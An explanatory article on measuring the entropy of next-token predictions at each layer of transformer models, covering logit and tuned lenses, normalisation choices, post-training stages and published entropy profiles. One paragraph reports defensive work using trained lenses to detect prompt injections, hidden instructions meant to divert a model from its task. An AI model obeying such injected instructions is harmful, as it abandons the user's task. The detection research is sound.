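# Entropy and next-token predictions across the layers of transformer language models, before and after post-training

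## What is a layer-wise next-token distribution, and what does its entropy measure?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the units of text the model handles, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of similarly built layers. The probabilities at the top of the stack are the model's next-token distribution. To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

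Researchers can also compute a next-token distribution from a layer in the middle of the model. After each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for every token of the text. Researchers can take a vector from layer 20 of a 48-layer model, skip the remaining 28 layers, and apply the model's output step to it directly. This gives the layer-wise distribution at layer 20, which covers the same vocabulary as the model's final distribution. Repeating this at every layer gives a series of distributions, and the entropy of each one measures how widely it spreads probability across the vocabulary.

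### One position, from embedding to probabilities

The text "The capital of Italy is" ends with the token "is". In a decoder-only transformer, the kind of model behind today's chat assistants, the computation at each position can use only that position and the ones before it. The model first replaces the token with its embedding, a vector whose values it learned during training. The largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Some newer models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens.

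Each layer then adds to the vector twice, first through its attention module and then through its feed-forward module (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention heads as moving information, taking it from the vectors at some positions and adding it to the vector at another. Without attention, nothing about "Italy" could reach the position of "is", and the model would have to predict the next word from "is" alone. The feed-forward module works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it several times longer, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to the original size.

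Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(Strictly, the attention module also takes in the vectors at all the earlier positions.) Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so the vector after the last layer, $L$, is just a sum:

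$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \big),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. For the largest GPT-2 the sum has 97 terms: the embedding, plus two for each of the 48 layers.

The equations omit normalisation. In most current models, each module rescales its own copy of the vector before using it, without rescaling the running total itself. After the last layer, the final normalisation rescales $h_L$ to a standard size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries; the older LayerNorm subtracts their mean first. Both then multiply each entry by a learned weight.

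Next comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the normalised vector produces one score per token, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 1 above another's gets about 2.7 times its probability.

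### Entropy, and what it leaves out

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose, for simplicity, that only three tokens get any probability after "The capital of Italy is", with 0.7 for "Rome", 0.2 for "a" and 0.1 for "the". The three terms are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. Here, $e^{0.80}$ is about 2.2. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy ranges from zero, when a single token has all the probability, to about 11.9 nats, when all tokens are equally likely.

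Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Lens* that statistics such as the mean and variance make little sense for tokens, because the tokens of a vocabulary have no natural order. Entropy does not depend on the order of the tokens, and it reduces 150,000 probabilities to a single number.

Entropy does not depend on which token has which probability. If "the" and "Rome" swap probabilities in the example, so that "the" has 0.7 and "Rome" has 0.1, the entropy is still 0.80 nats, although the most likely token has changed. To compare two distributions token by token, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log (P_i/Q_i)$, which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $Q$ assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. The KL divergence between the original and swapped distributions is about 1.17 nats.

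A long tail of unlikely tokens can add a good deal to entropy, so entropy is also not quite the same as confidence in the top token. If one token has probability 0.9 and one other token has the remaining 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If that 0.1 is instead spread evenly over the other 149,999 tokens of a 150,000-token vocabulary, the entropy rises to 1.52 nats, about as much as for four or five equally likely tokens, even though the top token still has probability 0.9. To check how much this matters in practice, Ali and colleagues counted the tokens in the smallest set holding 60% of the probability at each layer of four Llama and Gemma models. This count ignores the tail. Changes in entropy from one layer to the next correlated with changes in the count (rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88), so a rise in entropy usually, but not always, meant that more tokens were serious candidates.

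Nor does low entropy mean that a prediction is right. A model can put 0.99 on the wrong token.

Each position in a text has its own distribution and its own entropy, and a published figure is often the mean over many positions. A mean of 0.5 nats could come from ten positions at 0.5 each, or from nine at 0.05 and one at 4.55. In the second case, the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at nine positions and spreads it over many tokens at the tenth.

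Whoever runs a model can change the entropy of its output without touching the network, by setting the sampling temperature. The sampling program divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 turns the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy drops to 0.35 nats. A temperature of 2 gives 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.02 nats. As $T$ approaches zero, the program picks the top token every time. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at any temperature; only the gaps between them change. (A longer hidden vector would act just like a lower temperature, if the final normalisation did not fix its length first.)

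### Decoding a layer before the last

The basic method for obtaining a layer-wise distribution is the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it in two lines. The final logits depend on $h_L$, and $h_L$ equals the vector at some earlier layer, $h_\ell$, plus everything that the later layers add. Set those later additions to zero, and the output step applies to $h_\ell$ alone:

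$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big( W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell) \big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}$ and $W_U$ are the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, so applying the formula requires no extra training. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. Ali and colleagues call the sequence of entropies of $p_1$ to $p_L$ a token's entropy profile.

The method comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020. The distributions moved more or less steadily towards the final one across the layers, and were often close to it well before the last layer. The top token was sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers. Later layers produced shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. For example, in a sentence that described GPT-3 as "an aut...", the top continuation was "oreceptor" in a middle layer and became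 "oregressive" in later layers. By the middle of the network, the final top token was usually already among the most likely candidates.

One exception came from a test text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The obvious prediction at the second occurrence was a copy of the word, but the lens showed "plasma" near the top only in the very last layers. Nostalgebraist had also expected the early layers to resemble the input token and the late ones the output, with a gradual change in between. Instead, the input token dropped out of the top ranks after the first layer. A later check showed that the drop was somewhat less severe than it had seemed, since input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The first "plasma" in the test text kept an unusually high rank.

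GPT-2 was not trained to produce readable predictions at its middle layers. They are readable mostly because, as the sum above shows, every module adds to the same vector. This means $h_{20}$ and $h_{48}$ are in the same 1,600-dimensional space, and $h_{48}$ is $h_{20}$ plus the additions from 28 layers. If a layer adds little, the readout changes little. Nostalgebraist also suggested that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Even the embedding gives a meaningful readout in principle. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the unembedding directly follows the embedding. The best such a network can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

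Layers that share a vector space may still store information in different formats. Nostalgebraist pointed out that one could build a network with the same outputs as GPT-2 in which each layer first applies an arbitrary rotation to the vector. The logit lens would then produce meaningless predictions, even though all the information would still be there. Real networks are less extreme, but Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding mostly use a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers. A flat distribution at layer 5 may therefore mean that the network has not yet narrowed down the next token, or that layer 5 stores its information in a form the unembedding cannot decode properly. Entropy alone does not distinguish these cases, which is largely why other readouts exist.

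The formula also assumes that the model normalises the input to each module, not the running total. The original 2017 transformer normalised the running total after every addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network of this older type, explains that the logit lens breaks down there because an intermediate vector has missed a series of rescalings, and the final one cannot make up for them. Belrose and colleagues note that the newer arrangement is by far the more common among leading models.

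### The stages of post-training

Everything so far applies to any decoder-only transformer, however it was trained. Pretraining produces a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token of a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, illustrates how little a base model behaves like an assistant. Given a quiz question, a base model may well continue with another, because that is what usually follows one in its training text. Post-training then adjusts the weights but normally leaves the architecture alone, so the logit lens applies in the same form before and after.

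The usual first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, much as in pretraining but on chosen text.

Preference training follows, using one of two main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to favour answers with a high predicted reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. As *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, DPO takes pairs of answers to the same question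 and directly trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the other.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human taste with a check that a program can carry out: does the final number match the known answer, does the code pass its tests? The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open post-training recipe, which put this stage after preference training. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to maximise as

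$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)} \big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \big].$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is an answer sampled from the model $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term is again the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The model gets no extra reward from $r$ for having several ways to reach a right answer.

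A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and 4 of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 (the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation). The update then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely in their contexts, and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to estimate an answer's expected reward, which GRPO replaces with the group average.

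Not every model goes through all of these stages, so a comparison "before and after post-training" depends heavily on which two models are compared. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models were trained. The Think version went from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to a final stage with a variant of GRPO, on about 105,000 prompts and without a KL penalty. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the same base model to reinforcement learning. Comparing the base model with Think therefore mixes the effects of three stages, while comparing it with RL-Zero isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot separate the stages this way for the leading commercial models, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the product of many rounds of training whose full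 details the companies have not released. Layer-wise work also needs access to the hidden vectors, so it relies mostly on models with open weights.

Researchers who want to know whether post-training has narrowed a model's range often let it try each question several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, for example, report pass@1 as the average accuracy over 16 runs, and pass@16 as the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability $q$, then

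$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k,$$

and even a model that is right only a fifth of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in 16.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely at higher $k$. For example, one model might have a 50% chance of solving each question on a test, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both score 50% at pass@1, but at pass@16 the first scores almost 100% and the second still scores 50%. A model with zero entropy at every position would be like the second, because its 16 answers to each question would be identical.

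## How much does the measured entropy depend on the readout?

An entropy profile depends on both the model and the readout, which is the method used to turn each layer's hidden vector into next-token probabilities. The model's own output step defines this method at the last layer, but researchers have to choose one for every earlier layer. Different choices can therefore give different entropy profiles from the same hidden vectors. The simplest choice is whether to apply the final normalisation, and papers often don't make clear whether they did.

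### With and without the final normalisation

The raw readout multiplies the hidden vector by the unembedding and applies the softmax directly, so lengthening the vector scales up every logit by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. If the vector becomes three times as long without changing direction, the logits become 6, 3 and 0. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the top token's probability rises to 0.95 and the entropy falls to 0.21 nats.

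Length therefore acts as an inverse temperature: tripling it has the same effect as dividing $T$ by three. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves a general version of this for the softmax inside attention, and the same mathematics holds for a softmax over the vocabulary. As the temperature $T$ changes, the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial T} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3},$$

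where $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits, weighted by the current probabilities. A variance is never negative, so a longer vector always gives a lower entropy, unless all the logits are equal. In the example the variance is 0.42 at $T=1$, which means that a vector 10% longer loses about 0.04 nats.

This matters because the hidden vector is a running total, which tends to grow longer as layers add to it. If nine additions had the same length and were at right angles to one another, their sum would be three times as long as any one of them. When a raw entropy profile falls with depth, the vector may have turned towards one token, or it may only have grown longer.

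The final normalisation removes the effect of the vector's length, but its learned weights can also change the vector's direction, so the raw readout and the logit lens may give different top tokens as well as different entropies. Because the raw readout skips this normalisation, it does not give the model's actual output even at the last layer.

Even with a normalised readout, the effective temperature can change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B, an open research model, introduces two outlier dimensions with far more variance than the rest. Suppose a vector has 1,599 entries of size 1 and one entry of size 100. Its root mean square is about 2.7, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries by that factor. If a later layer cancels the outlier, RMSNorm leaves the ordinary entries at about full size. Provided the outlier had little effect on the logits,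 this has the same effect as lowering the temperature by a factor of 2.7, even though the ordinary entries were the same before normalisation in both layers.

Papers that use the same method name can use different readouts. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines the logit lens as the unembedding times the hidden vector, with no normalisation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the same name for the normalised version. In the paper by Ali and colleagues, the formula omits the normalisation, but the sample code applies it.

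### The case for leaving it out

In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the raw readout, omitting the normalisation because they found the entropy profiles less stable and harder to interpret with it. They treat the distribution at each layer as an internal "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, here next tokens.

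They do not plot the normalised profiles, so readers cannot compare them with the raw ones. They do report a training experiment in which a method that directly optimises an early layer scored higher without normalisation. This is a reason to prefer the raw readout as a training target, but it provides little evidence about which readout better measures a layer's uncertainty about the next token.

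Stability is also a weak argument for the raw readout, because if the hidden vector grows steadily, the raw profile will look smooth whatever the vector's direction does. Bumps in the normalised profile could be noise, or they could be real changes in the favoured tokens that the growing length hides in the raw profile. Ali and colleagues' results suggest that the bumps are not all noise. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a profile by finding the most similar ones, and it identified the model family almost perfectly from the normalised profiles of 12 models (F1 score of 98 out of 100). But each model had written its own text, so part of that signal may come from the text.

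A better argument for keeping the length is that an addition of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so a long vector may mark a prediction that is hard for later layers to change. But this depends on the vector's length relative to the additions still to come, which the raw readout does not measure. It multiplies the vector by an unembedding that the model applies only after normalisation. Raw profiles are reasonable as a description of the hidden vectors, but hard to defend as estimates of the uncertainty about the next token at a given layer.

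The problem is worse for single modules. Tan and colleagues define the entropy change of an attention module as

$$\Delta H = H(\text{raw output}) - H(\text{normalised input}),$$

and treat feed-forward modules the same way. Suppose the output points in exactly the same direction as the normalised input, and the input gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. If the output is a third as long as the input, the entropy change is +0.23 nats. If it is three times as long, the change is −0.63 nats. Tan and colleagues interpret a positive change as exploration and a negative one as convergence, but in this example the sign depends on length alone.

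They report positive entropy changes for attention in the Qwen3 models and negative ones in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The lengths of the attention output vectors could explain some of that contrast, but probably not all of it, because the cosine similarity between each module's output and the running total also differed between the two generations of Qwen, and cosine similarity does not depend on length. Recomputing the entropy changes with inputs and outputs rescaled to a common length would show how much of the contrast remains.

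### The tuned lens

Normalisation does not correct for an early layer that stores its information in a different format. By 2023, Belrose and colleagues had listed several models on which the logit lens did badly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a patch by nostalgebraist that ran the vector through the model's last layer before decoding it. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. These models are old now, but they were ordinary transformers, and a user cannot tell from the logit lens's formula whether a new model will behave like them.

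Belrose and colleagues also measured bias. They averaged the probability of each token over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two average distributions. An unbiased readout can be uncertain at individual positions, but its average probability for a token such as "the" should match the model's. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a divergence of 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats). By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

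They trace the logit lens's failures to two causes. First, the lens replaces everything the later layers add with zero, but those additions may be far from zero on average. If the later layers add roughly the same vector at every position, the lens errs in the same direction every time. The second cause is drift. The pattern of which dimensions vary together changes gradually with depth, and often sharply at the last layer, so earlier layers do not use the format that the unembedding was trained to read.

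The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing additions, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the format of layer $\ell$ to that of the last layer. The model itself stays frozen. For each layer, training looks for the $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ that minimise the average of

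$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_L \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)$$

over many positions, where $p_L$ is the model's final distribution. Each map starts as the identity, which makes the untrained tuned lens identical to the logit lens, and training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

The target is the model's own output, because a map trained on the word that actually comes next in the text could learn to make predictions the model does not. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does train tuned lenses on true probabilities, which are known because the sequences were generated from simple random processes. The paper warns that such a lens may reveal mechanisms the model does not use, and it repeats the main experiments with the model's output as the target.

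The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the true next token) on every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters. Maps trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, as expected if the format drifts gradually.

The entropy of the tuned lens is still not the "true" entropy of a layer. Suppose that, at an early layer, attention has not yet moved the country's name to the last position, so "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of France is" have the same vector there. The final distributions put all their probability on "Rome" and "Paris" respectively. If both sentences are equally common, the map that minimises the KL divergence gives each city a probability of 0.5. Its prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while both final distributions have an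 entropy of zero.

In general, the best possible lens outputs the average of the final distributions that can follow from a given vector, and the entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies. High tuned-lens entropy at layer 5 therefore shows that layer 5 does not yet determine the output, but the network may not be holding many candidates there. In the example, the vector contains nothing about either city. A logit lens applied to the same vector might produce a flat distribution or a sharply peaked but meaningless one.

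### Lenses from 2025 and 2026

The number of entries in the matrix $A_\ell$ is the square of the vector's length, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute in large models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniLens, which restricts the matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and the default rank of 64, this reduces each lens from 16.8 million parameters to about half a million. The reduction allowed the group to train 482 lenses on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, covering the residual stream and the attention and feed-forward modules in every layer.

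On GPT-2 Small, their rank-64 lenses had an average KL divergence from the final output of 0.60, against 0.54 for the full tuned lens. Early layers were the hardest to decode with both. They also trained low-rank lenses with the same number of parameters as the full version, and these matched its KL divergence almost exactly (0.539 against 0.543). Yet averaged over the layers, the two kinds of lens picked different top tokens at about one position in five. Lenses that fit the final output equally well can therefore disagree about what an intermediate layer predicts, though longer training might narrow the gap, since these lenses were trained for only 1,000 steps.

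Pettyjohn and colleagues also tested training objectives that need fewer computing resources, one of which is poorly suited to measuring entropy. It compares the lens with the model only on the model's most likely tokens, say the top 512, and renormalises the probabilities within that set. It doesn't control how much probability the lens puts on the rest of the vocabulary, where a long tail can add a lot of entropy. With this objective, the full KL divergence in the first four layers rose from 1.02 to 1.63. A second version, which also samples tokens from the tail and reweights them, kept it to 1.06 and still halved the memory needed for training.

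The group tested whether the lenses could help detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to divert a model from its task. They fitted an outlier detector to the layer-by-layer predictions on clean multiple-choice prompts and checked whether it flagged the tampered ones. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the detector's AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on one set of science questions was 0.80 with OmniLens and 0.68 with the logit lens. On another set, the scores were 0.67 and 0.56. These results are evidence that trained lenses pick up information the logit lens misses in large current models, too.

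The Jacobian lens, also from 2026, does away with training against the output. Where the logit lens skips the later layers, the Jacobian lens uses an estimate of what they do. For many texts, researchers compute how much each entry of the final vector would change if each entry of $h_\ell$ changed slightly. They average the resulting matrices and use the average as a translator:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

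The average covers final vectors at the current position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. The top tokens are therefore words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce now or later, so the entropy of this readout is not the entropy of a next-token prediction.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) worked out when the method should succeed. If hidden vectors were normally distributed, $J_\ell$ would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of the average present and future final vector. Real vectors are not normally distributed, and the later layers are not linear. On Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources shrank towards the end of the network, which may explain why the lens's readouts are poor in early layers.

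Yan and colleagues then built a version of the Jacobian lens from only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest influence on each other. On six sets of prompts, including multi-step questions, poetry and typing errors, they counted the places in the grid of layers and positions where a relevant intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The average count was 18.7 with the original lens, 22.1 with the 20% version and 16.5 with a version that kept only 1% of the pairs. With either the original or the 20% version, the top token matched the true next token for only about one layer, counting back from the end. They compared only variants of the Jacobian lens, so these figures can't be used to rank it against the tuned lens.

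A tuned lens learns to predict the final output. Pettyjohn and colleagues relay an observation from the Jacobian lens's creators that a tuned lens can therefore "skip ahead" past intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens is better suited to finding those steps. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer that applies both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the same vectors, and reports that in step-by-step reasoning, the Jacobian lens makes the answer readable earlier than the logit lens does. For measuring the entropy of next-token predictions, the best-supported choice is a lens trained with the full KL objective, ideally shown next to the plain logit lens.

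A decoder can also be too powerful. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studies Huginn, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly and then applies a "coda" of two more transformer blocks. The paper's "coda lens" passes intermediate vectors through those two blocks before the unembedding. The blocks convert the vectors into a format the unembedding can use, but they also perform further computation, which affects the resulting entropy.

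### Modules, entropy formulas and averages

All these readouts can be applied to the running total after a layer or to the output of a single attention or feed-forward module. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) decode the running total and both module outputs at every layer, each with the final normalisation. They caution that a module's distribution shows which tokens that one addition favours and is not a next-token prediction. Normalisation also hides how much the module matters, because it rescales an output a hundredth as long as the running total to the same standard size as one that dominates it. Without normalisation, length does affect the result. *Backward Lens* (2024), which decodes training gradients in a similar way, notes that very short vectors all decode to nearly the same distribution as a vector of zeros. If the unembedding has no bias term, that distribution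 is uniform, so a module that adds almost nothing would have close to the maximum measured entropy.

Entropy itself has variants. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy. Smaller values give more weight to unlikely tokens, and larger values give more weight to the top ones. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only the most likely token counts. The difference is large for distributions with long tails. Suppose again that the top token has probability 0.9, and that the remaining 0.1 either belongs to one rival or is spread evenly over 149,999 other tokens:

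| Order $\alpha$ | One rival (nats) | Long tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 9.63 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.33 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Infinity | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Ali and colleagues found that profiles were informative for $\alpha$ between roughly 0.5 and 20. Outside that range, profiles from different texts looked almost alike. Within that range, the choice of $\alpha$ hardly affected their classification results. A nearest-neighbour classifier told poems, scientific pieces and chat logs apart with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 at orders 0.5, 1 and 5, on one Gemma and one Llama model. Differences between profiles can therefore remain when $\alpha$ changes, but the table shows that entropy levels cannot be compared across orders.

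Most papers then average over tokens, and the result can depend on how they do it. Suppose a model writes one answer of 100 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.2 nats and another of 900 tokens with a mean of 0.6 nats. The average is 0.56 nats if every token counts equally, but 0.40 if every answer does. If post-training makes some answers longer, the average over all tokens can change even when the entropy within each kind of answer stays the same. Ali and colleagues mostly avoid averaging and instead join the profiles of successive tokens, which preserves their order.

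### The model's own text or a fixed text

The largest hidden difference between studies may be the text they use. Tan and colleagues measured entropy on each model's own answers to competition mathematics problems. To compare model families, Ali and colleagues gave each model a blank prompt and let it write 32 tokens. Belrose and colleagues used 16.4 million tokens of existing text. Yang and colleagues ran each model once over a prepared sequence, which could contain a wrong answer that the model would not have given.

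The kind of text affects the measured entropy. Ali and colleagues asked models to continue a short story, count its words or state its main idea, with 800 prompts for each task. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the task from the entropy profiles with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.98 across six models. Some prompts used stories with shuffled words to control for simple cues in the wording. But Tan and colleagues report that their patterns stayed stable when they switched from mathematics to general question answering. The broad shape of a profile may persist while its details shift enough for a classifier to detect. The two groups also used different readouts, so their results are hard to compare directly.

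When each model is measured on its own text, a difference in entropy before and after post-training may come from the text rather than from a change in how the model predicts a given text. For example, post-training might change only the first word of each answer, so that the base model starts telling a story and the post-trained model starts a calculation. Given the same text, the two models would make identical predictions at every later position. But the story might average 2 nats per token and the calculation 0.3, so a study of each model's own text would report a large fall in entropy throughout the answer. Even an unchanged model can get different averages at different sampling temperatures, because it writes different text.

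A fixed text removes this problem, since both models are given the same words at every position, but the text may suit one model better. Web pages are closer to the base model's training data, and conversations in a chat format are closer to what the post-trained model learned from. Measuring a model on its own text shows the entropy its users will encounter, while a fixed text shows how training changed its predictions in given contexts. Running both models over both models' answers gives four averages instead of two and separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the text.

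### A checklist for published profiles

- Does the readout reproduce the model's real output at the last layer? *Semantic Gravity Wells* checks this for every prompt. A raw readout will normally fail. So may a script that normalises the last vector twice, which is easy to do because some software returns it already normalised.
- If the readout is raw, does the paper also give the lengths of the hidden vectors?
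- If the lens is trained or estimated, what text and target did the researchers use, and did they fit it separately to each model? The average Jacobian, as *U-Space* (2026) notes, is specific to a single checkpoint.
- Do the distributions come from whole layers or from single modules, and does an entropy change treat input and output alike?
- Which entropy is it, and in which unit?
- Does the average run over tokens or over answers, and does the paper show the spread?
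- Who wrote the text, in what prompt format and at what sampling temperature, and did every model in the comparison get the same text?

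## How do entropy and the favoured tokens change from the first layer to the last?

Most published entropy profiles start high and end low. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes earlier findings as showing high entropy in the early layers and a sharp drop in the later ones. But the drop comes at different depths in different models, and some profiles do not start high.

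### Profile shapes by model family

Ali and colleagues; Tan, Wang and colleagues; and a separate group, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, have each compared profiles across several models, using text the models wrote themselves. The last group used step-by-step reasoning about mathematics, science and programming.

| Models | Readout | Shape of the profile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Logit lens | High at first, then gradually lower | Ali and colleagues |
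| Llama | Logit lens | Low at first, then a long high plateau and a late fall | Ali and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Raw | High at first, then gradually lower | Tan, Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Raw | High until about the last three layers | Tan, Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Raw | Falls mainly in the middle layers | Tan, Wang and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | Raw | Sharp early fall, slight rise, fluctuation, and another rise at the last layer | Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues |
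| Other reasoning models | Raw | High until the final layers, then a sharp fall | Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues |

Ali and colleagues compared 12 models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters and found that their entropy profiles grouped by family rather than by size. Profiles within a family also lined up when the group compared layers by relative depth, so that layer 6 of a 12-layer model corresponds to layer 18 of a 36-layer one. They conclude that a small model goes through the same sequence of rises and falls as larger models in its family, but in fewer, coarser steps. Tan, Wang and colleagues found similar consistency using a different readout and different text. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the predictions all narrowed gradually.

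The matching curves are better evidence for this than the near-perfect classifier score for model family. The same kind of classifier also sorted the profiles into four size classes almost perfectly (F1 score of 96 out of 100), so the profiles also differ by size. Ali and colleagues split their data at random into two halves, which would normally put profiles from every model in both, so the classifier only has to recognise 12 individual models. Leaving one model out entirely and checking whether its profile still matches its family would be a harder test.

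Tan, Wang and colleagues describe Qwen3's narrowing as gradual, while Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, whose models include Qwen3, report a sharp fall near the end. Neither group defines "gradual" or "sharp" numerically, so they may partly be describing similar curves. The depth at which entropy has fallen to half its starting value would be easier to compare.

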